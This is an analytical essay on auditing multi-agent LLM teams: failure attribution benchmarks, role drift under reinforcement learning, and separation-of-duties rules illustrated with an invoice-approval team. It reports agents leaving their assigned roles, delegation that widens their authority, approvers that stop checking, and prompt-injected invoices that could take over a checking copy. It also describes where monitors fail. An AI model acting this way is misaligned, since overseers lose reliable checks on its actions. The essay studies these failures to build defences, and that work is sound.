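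Methods may have improved on such benchmarks partly by learning how people write them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined this possibility in *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failures. Its builders replay a successful run up to some step, inject one error, and let the run continue. They keep only the runs that then fail, so the cause is known (*ReCast*, 2026).

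The injected errors left traces. In runs from a text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step in 310 of 311 cases, so a program could find the error by looking for the last step with any reasoning. GPT-4.1 found the error 58.8 percent of the time. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored over 99 percent, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

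A second benchmark in their audit mixed injected errors with natural failures, which agents had produced on their own. A simple program that used only the words of one step found 65.7 percent of the injected errors and 20.0 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 and 54.5 percent, respectively. A company that buys a specialized fault-finder, such as *AgenTracer*, should therefore ask how it performs on natural failures. *AgenTracer* is a small model that was trained on replayed and injected failures and beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18 percent.

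The same caution applies to the most surprising result from Zheng and colleagues. When asked, Qwen 7B, a small open model, identified the step at fault in at most 14.3 percent of failures by teams assembled for each task, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6 percent. They conclude that models contain more information about a failure than their answers show. That may be true, but the classifier was trained on the benchmark's labels, so it could have learned patterns in the labeling as well as signs of a real mistake.

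Some failures may have no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures of a single customer-service agent to look for an action that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 (11.1 percent). Usually the agent had given up, for example by passing the customer to a human, when it could still have finished the job. By convention, the step where the agent gave up is then labeled the decisive error, which is why always naming the last step was right up to 96 percent of the time. An orchestrator that stops too early would pose the same problem in a team, because every agent's work could be correct so far and no single action would have ruined the task.

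### Several errors and several suspects

Other failures involve too many errors for a single verdict to cover. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a benchmark whose labelers marked every error they found, 81 percent of traces contained more than one error, with an average of four.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, try to find out which errors lead to others. For each pair of error types A and B, they count how often A comes first and how much more common B is in runs that contain A:

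Δ(A, B) = P(B | A) − P(B | no A)

Two errors can appear together without one causing the other, so the next step is to test the most promising pairs. A language model repairs error A in a recorded run, the agent continues from there with the tool results held constant, and another model judges whether error B still occurs. In TRAIL, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context. The resulting map of causes helps a model find errors, because once it has found A it can check for B.

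With this help, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for identifying the types of error rose from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100 on general research tasks and from 26.7 to 39.0 on coding tasks. Its accuracy at naming both the type and the exact place of an error was still only 15.3 percent on research tasks and 2.0 percent on coding tasks. Because the map links types of error rather than agents, it could suggest that a misread source tends to produce a wrong calculation, but the trace is still needed to identify which agent made each error.

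When several agents may be at fault, blaming all of them can earn substantial partial credit. Xu and Gao found that on Aegis, a benchmark that asks for all the agents at fault, accusing the whole team scored 49.2 percent on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent. When only the exact set counted, GPT-4.1 was right 20.7 percent of the time and accusing the whole team was right 1.5 percent of the time. Partial credit is a poor guide if the accusation has consequences, such as taking an agent out of service.

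Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, take a more honest approach to doubt. Instead of one step, their method returns a stretch of consecutive steps C that contains the decisive error t* with a chosen probability:

P(t* ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.2, the stretch of the log should contain the error at least 80 percent of the time. The method needs old failures whose decisive step is known. A model gives every step a suspicion score. In one version, the software adds up these scores from the start of the log and cuts off the rest of the log once the total passes a threshold. For each old failure, it finds the lowest threshold that would have kept the decisive step. With 99 old failures, it uses the 80th smallest of these thresholds for new cases.

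On Who&When, the best version could rule out only about 31 percent of the steps at this level of confidence, so the manager would still have to read about 21 steps of a 30-step log. This result shows how much uncertainty a single confident verdict can hide, although the suspicion scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and a better one might narrow the search.

The guarantee holds only if new failures resemble the old ones. A company that starts letting its orchestrator reassign roles during a run should collect new examples before relying on the guarantee. The method also assumes one decisive error per run, so it doesn't solve the problem Hou and colleagues address.

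### Running the failure again

The most convincing way to apply the definition of a decisive error is to run the experiment it describes, but many methods don't. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses the Who&When definition and finds the right agent in over half of the per-task failures on average, but it relies only on a model's reasoning about what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They want researchers to restore the team to the moment before the suspected error, change only that error, and let the team continue.

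TraceElephant allows a limited version of this. Its replay method corrects the suspected step, then runs only the next three steps. This raised step accuracy over all 220 failures slightly, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps partly because many failures came from flaws in the system's design, so even a good correction might not have led to success.

Restoring the exact moment is difficult, and replays can agree with one another without matching the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator,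 so the restored runs had different tool failures. Saving the position as well removed every difference. The test followed a fixed script with no language model, and the final grade was the same each time, so it doesn't show how often an inaccurate replay would change a verdict.

Which step gets blamed can also depend on which model does the rerun. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) looked for the step in a failed run at which a correction would help most. In a household game, this was usually the same step for different models. In an online shopping task, it often differed. Correcting the step that suited the original agent raised that agent's score by 0.17, while correcting the step that suited another model raised it by only 0.10. If the company replaces the verifier's model after a failure and then reruns the task, it learns what would have helped the new verifier, which may not be what would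 have helped the old one.

Teams with changing roles add a difficulty of their own. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the agent that acts at step t depends on everything that happened before:

a(t) = g(h_{t−1})

Here h_{t−1} is the history up to the previous step and g is the team's way of choosing who goes next. If the investigator corrects the writer's figure, the history changes, so the orchestrator may assign the rest of the report to a different agent. If that agent makes a new mistake, the rerun fails and the writer's error no longer counts as decisive, although the figure was just as wrong. The investigator can force the orchestrator to repeat its original assignments, which tests the effect of the writer's error alone, or let it choose again, which tests what the team would have done. The two reruns can lead to different conclusions about whether the same agent was at fault,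 so a report on the failure should state which one the investigator used.

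## When agents with fixed roles stop doing their assigned job

Role drift means that an agent's behavior moves away from its assigned role while the role stays the same on paper. In the invoice team, B might keep the title of approver but stop reading the supplier file because nearly every invoice is genuine. The organization chart would still show an independent check on every payment. Failure attribution starts with a failed task, so if the team's results improve while an agent stops doing its job, nobody has a reason to read the trace.

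### Training that rewards only the final answer

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) showed in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* how training can cause role drift. They studied chains of language models, which are simpler than most agent teams. Each model had one role and kept the same role instructions throughout. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so it was the same whether a model had done its own work or another model's. If doing another model's work led to right answers more often, training reinforced it.

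The first chain answered yes-or-no questions. One model wrote a search query, a search program fetched Wikipedia passages, and a Reader was supposed to answer from those passages. To test whether the Reader used them, the researchers altered the passages. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passages put Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader doing its job would answer no.

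The Reader followed the altered evidence 86 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 54 percent afterwards, according to the paper's text, though its results table gives the later figure as 59 percent. A Reader that ignored the passages would score about 51 percent. The trained Reader's accuracy on ordinary questions rose over the same period. The search program sometimes fetched the wrong passage, and the Reader already knew many of the facts, so an answer from memory was often more likely to be correct.

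In the second chain, a Decomposer split a hard question into simpler ones, and a much smaller Solver answered them in order. Suppose the hard question is "What is the population of the country that contains Mount Everest?" The Decomposer should first ask which country that is, then ask "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the Solver's first answer. If it instead asks "What is the population of Nepal?", it has answered the first question itself, which was part of the Solver's job.

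The share of the Decomposer's sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14 percent before training to 60 percent after. The Reader had drifted gradually, but the Decomposer's rate tripled in a single round after the fourth, so a check at round four would have given little warning. The chain's accuracy rose from 24 to 55 percent. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for leaving the role, accuracy reached only 30 percent. Across three training runs, an average of 86 percent of the gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 percentage points.

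### How the Role Anchor penalty works

The penalty, which Cao and colleagues call Role Anchor, rests on a simple comparison. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). The researchers calculate these probabilities once with the role instructions and once with a neutral prompt that leaves out the key restrictions. For a possible next word v, the role utility is

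u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

It is positive if the role instructions make the word more likely and negative if they make it less likely. The training then follows these steps:

1. Calculate u for the five words the model currently considers most likely.
2. Subtract the average of the five values from each one. This leaves only the role's preference for some words over others.
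3. Do the same, for the same words, with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.
4. Take the difference between the two results for each word, square it, and average the squares over the words and over all positions in the text. This is the penalty L.
5. Train the model to maximize the reward minus λL, where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

This invented example has only two candidates for the word after "What is the population of". Each cell gives the value for "#1" and then for "Nepal", using natural logarithms.

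| | Probability, role prompt | Probability, neutral prompt | Role utility | After subtracting the average | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.47, −0.92 | 0.69, −0.69 | – |
| The role prompt has lost its effect | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.48 |
| The role prompt has the same effect as before | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.92, −0.47 | 0.69, −0.69 | 0 |

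In the second row, the model gives the same probabilities under both prompts, so its role instructions no longer matter. The penalty is the average of 0.69² and 0.69², or 0.48.

In the last row, the model now writes "Nepal" half the time instead of a fifth of the time, yet the penalty is zero because the role prompt still pushes it towards "#1" as strongly as before. Role Anchor preserves the effect of the instructions but lets the model's underlying habits change. This is deliberate, since the model has to be able to learn, but it means a low penalty doesn't prove that an agent is doing its job. Cao and colleagues were therefore right to measure the behavior separately.

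### What staying in role cost

| Percent, after training | Without Role Anchor | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader chain: correct answers | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| Reader follows altered evidence | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| Reader is right despite an unrelated passage | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| Decomposer chain: correct answers | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| Sub-questions that contain an answer | 59.6 | 14.3 |

The Reader lost about seven points of accuracy and went back to using its evidence, while the Decomposer's chain lost 25 points. Cao and colleagues treat this loss as a measure of how much of the improvement depended on the agent not doing its assigned job.

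That interpretation is plausible but a little too strong. With Role Anchor, successive changes to the Decomposer pointed in almost unrelated directions (a similarity of 0.07, against 0.36 without it). This could mean that nothing useful was left to learn, as the researchers suggest, or that the penalty blocked some legitimate learning. The Decomposer chain's accuracy also varied with the strength of the penalty, so the 86 percent figure would probably differ at another setting.

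The experiments show that drift can happen but don't measure how common it is. They cover two chains of small Qwen models, with at most 7 billion parameters, tested on 176 and 200 questions. Cao and colleagues deliberately paired the Decomposer with a very weak Solver, so it had more to gain from doing the Solver's work than it would have with a Solver that could answer the abstract questions.

Role Anchor also requires access to the model's probabilities and the ability to retrain it, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use Role Anchor. But the company can still change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. For example, the finance manager could put a different account number in a test copy of the supplier file and check B's verdict.

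### Agents that overstep without any training

Agents can also leave their roles because they don't follow their instructions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists this as "disobey role specification" in MAST, its taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. The category includes cases where one agent behaves like another. In ChatDev, the software team described earlier, the chief product officer agent once ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Correcting the role specifications improved ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percent.

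In MAST's current revision, which covers 1,642 traces, this failure accounts for only 1.5 percent. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, with at least one agent doing work that belonged to another role in 42.67 percent of ChatDev tasks and 25.33 percent of MetaGPT tasks. Different models probably explain part of the gap, since Yang and colleagues used small ones and found that smaller models overstepped more. The figures also measure different things. The 1.5 percent appears to be a share of all failures found, because MAST's three categories of failure add up to 100 percent (44.2, 32.3 and 23.5, as given by Elina, 2026, in *Maat*). Yang and colleagues' figures are shares of tasks, and they count a task even if the overstep did no damage.

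It is less clear whether overstepping does damage than how often it happens. In ChatDev, tasks with an overstep scored 20.75 percent lower on quality and took 86.24 percent longer. Hard tasks might cause both the overstepping and the poor results, so this comparison alone proves little. Yang and colleagues got better evidence of harm by detecting signs of overstepping in the model's internal activity and steering the model back towards its role. Overstepping fell to under 8 percent of tasks on both systems, quality rose by 10 to 11 percent, and the work finished at least 1.5 times as fast.

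An earlier attempt brought smaller gains. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, compared each agent's text with every role description in the team and trained agents to match their own description most closely. With a Llama model, overstepping fell from 43.4 to 0.2 percent and task success rose by 5.9 points. With a Qwen model, overstepping fell from 46.4 to 8.4 percent but success rose by only 1.4 points, so many of the oversteps must have been fairly harmless, at least in that test.

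### Senior agents that keep the title and skip the duty

An agent can fail at its own job without taking over anyone else's. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in senior positions where they had to turn other people's material into a decision or report.

In one test, an agent acting as area chair of a scientific conference read a paper and four reviews, then made a recommendation to a second agent, the program chair, which decided whether to accept the paper. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the decision the real conference had made, while the fourth cited details of the paper and supported that decision. The program chair followed the three vague reviews in 20 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

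A model that follows the majority might have reached the same decision from the paper alone, so following isn't always a failure. The reviews accounted for none of Claude Opus 5's 20 percent rate, but for 47 points of GLM-5.3's 71 percent. Spelling out the chairs' duties reduced the average rate across models from 48 to 28 percent, but it also made them depart more often from well-argued majorities.

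The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of these 944 cases. Both read the same paper, so some agreement is natural, but a second level of review that changes about one decision in a hundred adds little protection.

Agents did much better when they could check a fact against a record. As judges, they repeated a planted false statement about a case's history in only 2.9 percent of rulings. But as chairs of a parliamentary committee, they left out both of a witness's stated limitations in 20 to 65 percent of the claims they cited. So B may be fairly reliable at comparing two account numbers, but it could easily leave A's note that "the supplier hasn't confirmed this account" out of its report to the manager.

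### Permission that widens from one handoff to the next

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to look at a supplier's details without changing them. The agent tells a helper to "sort out the supplier's details", and the helper replaces the account number. The helper followed its instructions, and the first agent only shortened the manager's request, but together they changed details that the manager had only allowed them to read.

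Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this authority drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In their example, a coding agent's permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit the settings of a live system. They treat it as one form of constraint drift, in which a rule stated at the start loses its force as agents summarize, delegate and act. In a related form, a log may record that an agent deleted a file but not whether anyone had authorized it.

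Their argument is convincing, but their experiment didn't test it. They replayed 4,979 traces to look for leaks of private information. Filtering the team's final output reduced leaks there from 27.2 to 2.9 percent, while leaks in messages between agents stayed at 68.8 percent. Agents can therefore break a rule without the final answer showing it, but the experiment didn't measure how often delegation widens an agent's authority. *MasDrift* (2026) proposes a benchmark for that question, including cases with no attacker.

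An auditor can look for widening authority without reading every message. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a detector that lists the kinds of actions and data an agent uses early in a delegated task. The detector raises an alarm if the agent later does something new and risky, such as editing a sensitive file, and the record contains no approval for broader authority. It misses actions that exceed the agent's authority from the start, because they become part of the baseline. It also misses an approver that stops opening the supplier file, because skipping a step adds no new kind of action.

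### Scoring messages against a role contract

Another proposal tests each message before the rest of the team can read it. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, give every role a contract that lists what its holder must do and must not do. B's contract might require it to compare account numbers and forbid it to enter amounts. The software then calculates a drift score for each message:

E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic

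D_out measures how far the message is from the agent's own role, and D_leak how much it resembles the work of other roles. D_ling rises if the agent does something in conversation that its role doesn't allow, such as delegating work. D_logic counts broken contract rules. In a pilot, the researchers set the four weights at 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and messages they had labeled as drifted averaged

0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 = 1.47

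compared with 0.36 for messages that stayed in role.

When a message doesn't fit its agent's role, the system has a model rewrite it and scores the new version before passing it on. In teams of twelve agents doing office work, 93.5 percent of messages fit their agents' roles under this system, compared with 78.2 percent under a fixed workflow. The task success rate was 76.4 percent, compared with 66.8 percent. The figures for role fit are less certain than those for task success because an automated judge decided whether messages fit.

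Rewriting messages could make an auditor's job harder. If the trace keeps only the corrected version, B will seem to have stayed in its role all along. The trace should therefore also store the original message and its score. The method also assumes predefined roles, and Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that strict boundaries are harder to define when responsibilities are fluid. If the orchestrator makes A the approver but leaves A's old contract in force, the software may treat a proper approval as drift.

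Badly written contracts can do more harm than good. Elina tested a checker that applies fixed rules, with no language model, to the data agents hand over. Of the 94 times the checker stopped the work, 35 were false alarms caused by its own faults. When those stops counted as failed work, teams with the checker did worse than teams without it in four of six workflows.

### What the organization chart leaves out

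Suppose an auditor reviews six months of invoices. Under the company's chart, A prepares each invoice, B approves it and C pays it. The log shows B's approval on every invoice, and no money has gone missing. B may still not have checked anything. If A wrote "matches the supplier file" in each summary and B repeated it, the company had only one check, though its records show two. The Solver repeated answers that the Decomposer had planted in much the same way.

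Error rates for each role would be misleading too. B would seem to be an excellent approver because A's entries were good. If the manager then replaced A with a cheaper model, B's error rate would rise sharply although nothing about B had changed. The role-aware way of assigning blame could also mislead, since it may assume that B could have caught an error even though B had stopped looking for errors months earlier. A drifting agent leaves only its old title as a record of its role, whereas an agent that openly chooses a new role, as in Dochkina's experiments, at least leaves a statement of what it took on.

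So the auditor has to test what B does. The auditor can easily check the trace to see whether B opened the supplier file before approving, but that doesn't prove that the file affected the decision. To find out, the auditor can change the file in a test copy and see whether B's decision changes, as in the test of the Reader. The auditor should repeat such tests after any retraining, because the Decomposer's behavior changed within a single round. Access rules outside the model can stop B from making payments but can't make it compare account numbers carefully.

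One could object that drift is harmless if the results improve. The Decomposer's chain answered 55 percent of questions correctly when it drifted and 30 percent when it didn't, so someone who only wants answers would sensibly prefer the drift. Drift can also be a sign that the roles were badly designed. If the Decomposer can find the answers itself, the developer might do better to remove the Solver and give the Decomposer the whole job, so that the chart matches what the agents do.

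But the objection holds only if future work resembles the work on which the improvement was measured. The drifted Reader did better on ordinary questions but much worse once the evidence changed, which is when a system that looks things up is most useful. An approver can fail in the same way. If 999 invoices in 1,000 are genuine, an agent that approves everything is right 99.9 percent of the time, but its one mistake is to approve the $4,800 payment it was meant to stop.

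## Separation of duties when agents can change roles

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out two conflicting steps, such as preparing and approving the same payment. Access rules can stop an agent from approving an invoice it prepared, but they can't make a second agent read the supplier file carefully. A company with fixed roles can enforce separation of duties with a list of who does what. If agents rotate through the roles, a common way of enforcing the rule still lets an agent approve its own work. A stricter version prevents this, but the agent that prepares the work and the agent that approves it may still make the same mistakes.

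### Where the rule comes from

*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) traces separation of duties in computer security to a remark by R. Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a single-key lock because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Clark and Wilson's 1987 policy for commercial systems made separation of duties one of its two main defenses against fraud and error. The policy gives each step of a process to a different person and bars anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. In practice, administrators had to work out by hand who could do what. This was hard, so they rarely redid it, which would be a serious weakness in a team of agents whose roles change every hour.

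The US standards agency NIST includes the rule as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). AC-5, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, requires an organization to document which duties need different individuals and set its access permissions to match. Staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. The copy in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that violations can span several systems. For example, A might prepare an invoice in the accounting software and approve it on the bank's website under another account name, and neither system would show a conflict.

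AC-5 refers to individuals, so it is unclear how to apply it to software. NIST has a project to adapt its controls to AI, including multi-agent systems.

### Static, dynamic and history-based rules

A principal is an identity to which a system attaches permissions and responsibility, such as a person, an account or an agent. Separation rules restrict principals in three main ways:

- A static rule bars a principal from ever being authorized for two conflicting roles. If A can prepare invoices, it can never approve any.
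- A dynamic rule allows a principal to be authorized for both roles but not to hold both in one session, meaning one stretch of work under a login.
- A history-based rule allows a principal to take both roles, even on the same day, but not on the same item.

Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*, give exact definitions of static and dynamic rules. Each rule consists of a set of roles R and a number n, which is at least 2. Under a static rule, no user may have n or more of the roles in R. Under a dynamic rule, every session s must satisfy

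|active(s) ∩ R| < n

where active(s) is the set of roles in use during that session. If R contains the preparer, approver and payer, then n = 2 bars an agent from holding any two of these roles, while n = 3 only bars it from holding all three.

Simon and Zurko consider the static rule too rigid for real organizations, because people often have good reasons to act in both roles. The rule also prevents rotation entirely. But it suits a team with fixed roles, and an auditor can check it by reading one list.

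The dynamic rule seems the obvious choice for a team that rotates. Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate it with an employee authorized as both a cashier and a supervisor. A supervisor can approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer, so the employee has to drop the cashier role before acting as a supervisor. Dropping the role forces the drawer to close, which removes the conflict.

Dropping the preparer role has no such effect on an invoice:

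1. At 9:00, A activates the preparer role and enters invoice 417 with the fraudster's account number.
2. At 9:05, A drops the preparer role.
3. At 9:06, A activates the approver role. The software allows this because A has no conflicting role active.
4. At 9:07, A approves invoice 417.

Agent A never held both roles at once, so it obeyed the dynamic rule. Agents may not even need to give up one role before taking the other, because the formal definition tests each session separately. An agent running two sessions in parallel could be the preparer in one and the approver in the other. A company would need an additional limit across sessions to prevent that.

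A history-based rule stops A at 9:07. Simon and Zurko describe the history as a table with three dimensions: who acted, what they did and what they did it to. Let H(p, a, i) be 1 if principal p has performed action a on item i, and 0 if it hasn't. The rule for approvals is then

p may approve i only if H(p, prepare, i) = 0

The software blocks A from approving invoice 417 because H(A, prepare, 417) = 1, which means A prepared it. A can still approve invoice 418 if C prepared it, so the agents can keep switching roles from one invoice to the next.

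The term "history-based" can mislead, because Simon and Zurko's definition is weaker than this rule. It only bars one party from performing *all* the steps on an item, so A could prepare and approve an invoice as long as C paid it. However, their authorization toolkit, Adage, can express the stricter rule with a condition called NeverDid, which allows an action only if a specified earlier action never took place. Another condition, HasDone, enforces the order of steps, for example by preventing the software from issuing a check until someone has approved it.

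Nash and Poland described a rule of this kind that companies already used but that the standard security mechanisms of their time couldn't implement. They proposed that a different user perform each transaction on an object, which Simon and Zurko call object-based separation. The 2001 NIST model has static and dynamic rules but no component for history, so a company can't assume that software built to that model will stop A at 9:07.

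Under a history-based rule, the software has to check the trace to see who prepared the invoice before it allows the approval. In the earlier cases, an investigator read the trace after something had gone wrong. If the record of who prepared the invoice is missing or wrong, the rule fails, which is a strong reason to follow AC-5 and keep an orchestrator that hands out permissions from editing that record.

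### Nine hundred invoices under random assignment

Suppose the orchestrator assigns every step of 900 invoices at random, so that each of the three agents is equally likely to take each step. Whichever agent prepares an invoice then has a one-in-three chance of approving it too. On average, agents approve their own entries on

900 × 1/3 = 300 invoices

For an invoice to pass through three different agents, the approver must differ from the preparer, which has a probability of 2/3, and the payer must be the one agent left, which has a probability of 1/3:

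900 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 200 invoices

The table shows all the possible patterns and what three versions of a history-based rule would do with them.

| Who handled the invoice | Invoices | No agent may do all three steps | No agent may approve its own entries | No agent may do two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different agents | 200 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One prepared and approved, another paid | 200 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
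| One prepared and paid, another approved | 200 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| One approved and paid, another prepared | 200 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| One agent did everything | 100 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Invoices allowed | 900 in total | 800 | 600 | 200 |

Simon and Zurko's definition, in the third column, would not affect 200 of the 300 self-approved invoices. A dynamic rule could allow all 900, as long as each agent dropped one role before taking the next.

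In practice, the orchestrator would give a blocked invoice to another agent rather than abandon it. Every invoice has two possible approvers if the only rule is that agents can't approve their own entries, but only one possible payer if no agent can do more than one step on the same invoice.

The finance manager probably needs only the rule about approval, plus ordinary software to check that the invoice was approved and that nobody has changed it since. Then an agent that prepared an invoice gains little by also paying it. The strictest rule adds protection if the payer is supposed to use judgment, for instance by questioning an unusual amount.

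### Whether two copies of one model count as two parties

All these rules compare identities, so someone has to decide which identities belong to the same party. Simon and Zurko faced this problem with employees who had several accounts. They wanted to separate duties between people, not just accounts, so Adage grouped each person's accounts. The software couldn't confirm that a group was complete, so an administrator had to check by other means.

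Even a complete list of accounts doesn't establish that agents' duties are separate. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe a static policy as a way to require a minimum number of users to cooperate to complete a sensitive task. Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a human being in the NIST model, for simplicity. They also explain that organizations give separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests to make collusion less likely. Two copies of one model have the same skills, and the copy that checks the work has no career or reputation that depends on catching the other's mistakes.

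It helps to ask separately whether A and B have different accounts, different information and different judgment.

Separate accounts are the easiest to arrange. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that tasks sharing one model can have different identities and permissions. If hidden text in a forged invoice takes control of A, separate accounts keep A from approving the invoice on its own. But B will read the same invoice, and because B is a copy of A, the text may well take control of B too.

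Separate information means B doesn't depend on A for the facts. If A writes "supplier confirmed the new account" in a shared memory, B may accept it even though nobody called the supplier. The manager can have B read the original invoice and the supplier file without A's notes, then compare B's findings with A's entries. This catches copying errors and omissions. It doesn't help if someone has already put the fraudster's number in the supplier file, because both agents will find the same false match.

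Separate judgment means that B tends to make different mistakes from A. The probability that a mistake gets past both agents is

P(A is wrong) × P(B misses it, given that A is wrong)

Suppose A makes a mistake on 2 percent of the 900 invoices, or 18. If B misses 2 percent of those, an average of 0.36 bad invoices get through. If B misses half of them because it misreads invoices in the same way as A, nine get through. B's overall error rate could be 2 percent in both cases, so testing B alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The manager has to test B on invoices that A got wrong.

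Pappu and colleagues' results give some evidence that even different models get the same questions wrong. On their general knowledge test, the best member of the team was wrong on 13.5 percent of questions, and all four were wrong on 8.2 percent. So when the best model failed, the other three also failed about 61 percent of the time (8.2 divided by 13.5). If each of the other three had been right only half the time, with unrelated errors, the figure would have been 12.5 percent. The same calculation gives 51 percent for the graduate science test and 79 percent for the mathematics test, though two of the four models were weak at mathematics.

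These figures overstate how often a second model would fail as a checker. Two models can both be wrong but give different answers, and the disagreement would alert the manager. Invoices also differ from exam questions because B can look up the answer. Still, using a second company's model doesn't make B's judgment independent, and copies of one model probably share at least as many errors as different models do.

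An orchestrator can undo the separation even if A and B differ in all three respects. It has a large influence on the verdict if it chooses the approver, writes the approver's instructions and decides which documents the approver reads. It may have more direct power if it can act as any of its agents. In the NIST model, a senior role can inherit the permissions of junior ones, so Ferraiolo and colleagues apply the static rule to inherited roles too. Under that rule, an orchestrator couldn't inherit both the preparer's and the approver's permissions.

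*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the orchestrator as a separate principal, below the human user and the company that runs the system. It argues that the orchestrator shouldn't be trusted automatically, and that software should evaluate each action the orchestrator proposes. For the invoice team, this could mean that the orchestrator picks an eligible approver, while the finance manager writes the approver's instructions and decides which documents the approver reads. The device that Nash and Poland studied had a similar safeguard. A manager chose the officers who would authorize transactions each day but couldn't be one of them. However, the documentation let small companies combine the two jobs.

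### Roles, documents and programs in current designs

Recent designs for agents apply parts of this older work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which agents trade services. Each agent would register its roles, such as "data analyst" or "code executor", and the market's software would link each role to the actions the agent may take and the data it may read. An agent's roles, and therefore its permissions, could vary with context.

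Linking roles to permissions in software addresses a problem with the free-form role names in Dochkina's experiments. An agent that called itself "vendor integrity reviewer" would not gain permission to approve payments unless the software linked that permission to the role. But this doesn't by itself separate duties, because an agent registered as both preparer and approver could prepare and approve the same invoice unless another rule prevented it.

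The proposal also gives every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. This would help an investigator find the company responsible, but it wouldn't show which agents are independent of one another, since one company owns A, B and C. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one base model, which they count as an advantage for coordination because it reduces misalignment within the group. This similarity is a drawback when one agent has to check another. The proposal's wider plan relies on several layers of defense whose failures are largely uncorrelated, and copies of one model may not meet that condition.

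A system for managing the documents that agents read, described by Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, enforces a rule very close to the one for invoices. If v is a version of a document, then

approver(v) ≠ author(v)

In ContextNest's "governed" mode, even a reviewer can't approve a version they wrote. The software applies this rule where it changes a document's status, so nobody can avoid it by using a different screen or program. The same person can still write one document and approve another, as a history-based rule allows. The rule doesn't apply outside governed mode, and by default ContextNest approves new documents automatically, which suits an author working alone. ContextNest also doesn't protect against an agent that impersonates an authorized user.

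ContextNest doesn't cover payments, but it could protect a document like the supplier file that B consults. Suppose A adds a new account number to the file and C approves the change. C could then prepare an invoice using that number, and B would find that it matches. Two agents handled each record, but C was involved in both the payment and the evidence B used to check it. Simon and Zurko's definition can cover this case because it can apply to a "collection of targets" as well as a single one. The company could therefore treat an invoice and any recent change to the supplier's account as one item.

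Comparing the author's name with the approver's can also let through text that nobody has reviewed. If A drafts a version and B corrects a comma and saves a new version, B is the new version's author. As stated, the ContextNest rule would let A approve the new version, although A wrote nearly all of it.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a system from Amazon for running agents, go further and make separation of duties a general design principle. Whoever can author an effect may not authorize it. An agent can compile a program it has written with one permission, but needs a different and much broader one to run the result. By default, another model reviews each such run. (Agents can also write small tools for themselves, but these can't exceed the permissions the agent already has.)

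Splitting the permissions is useful even if one agent later receives both, because a human has to decide to grant the second one. But the protection then depends on that human's decision. Eisenach and colleagues say that L3M doesn't stop someone from giving one agent access to both a project's private source code and any website, which would let the agent send the code anywhere.

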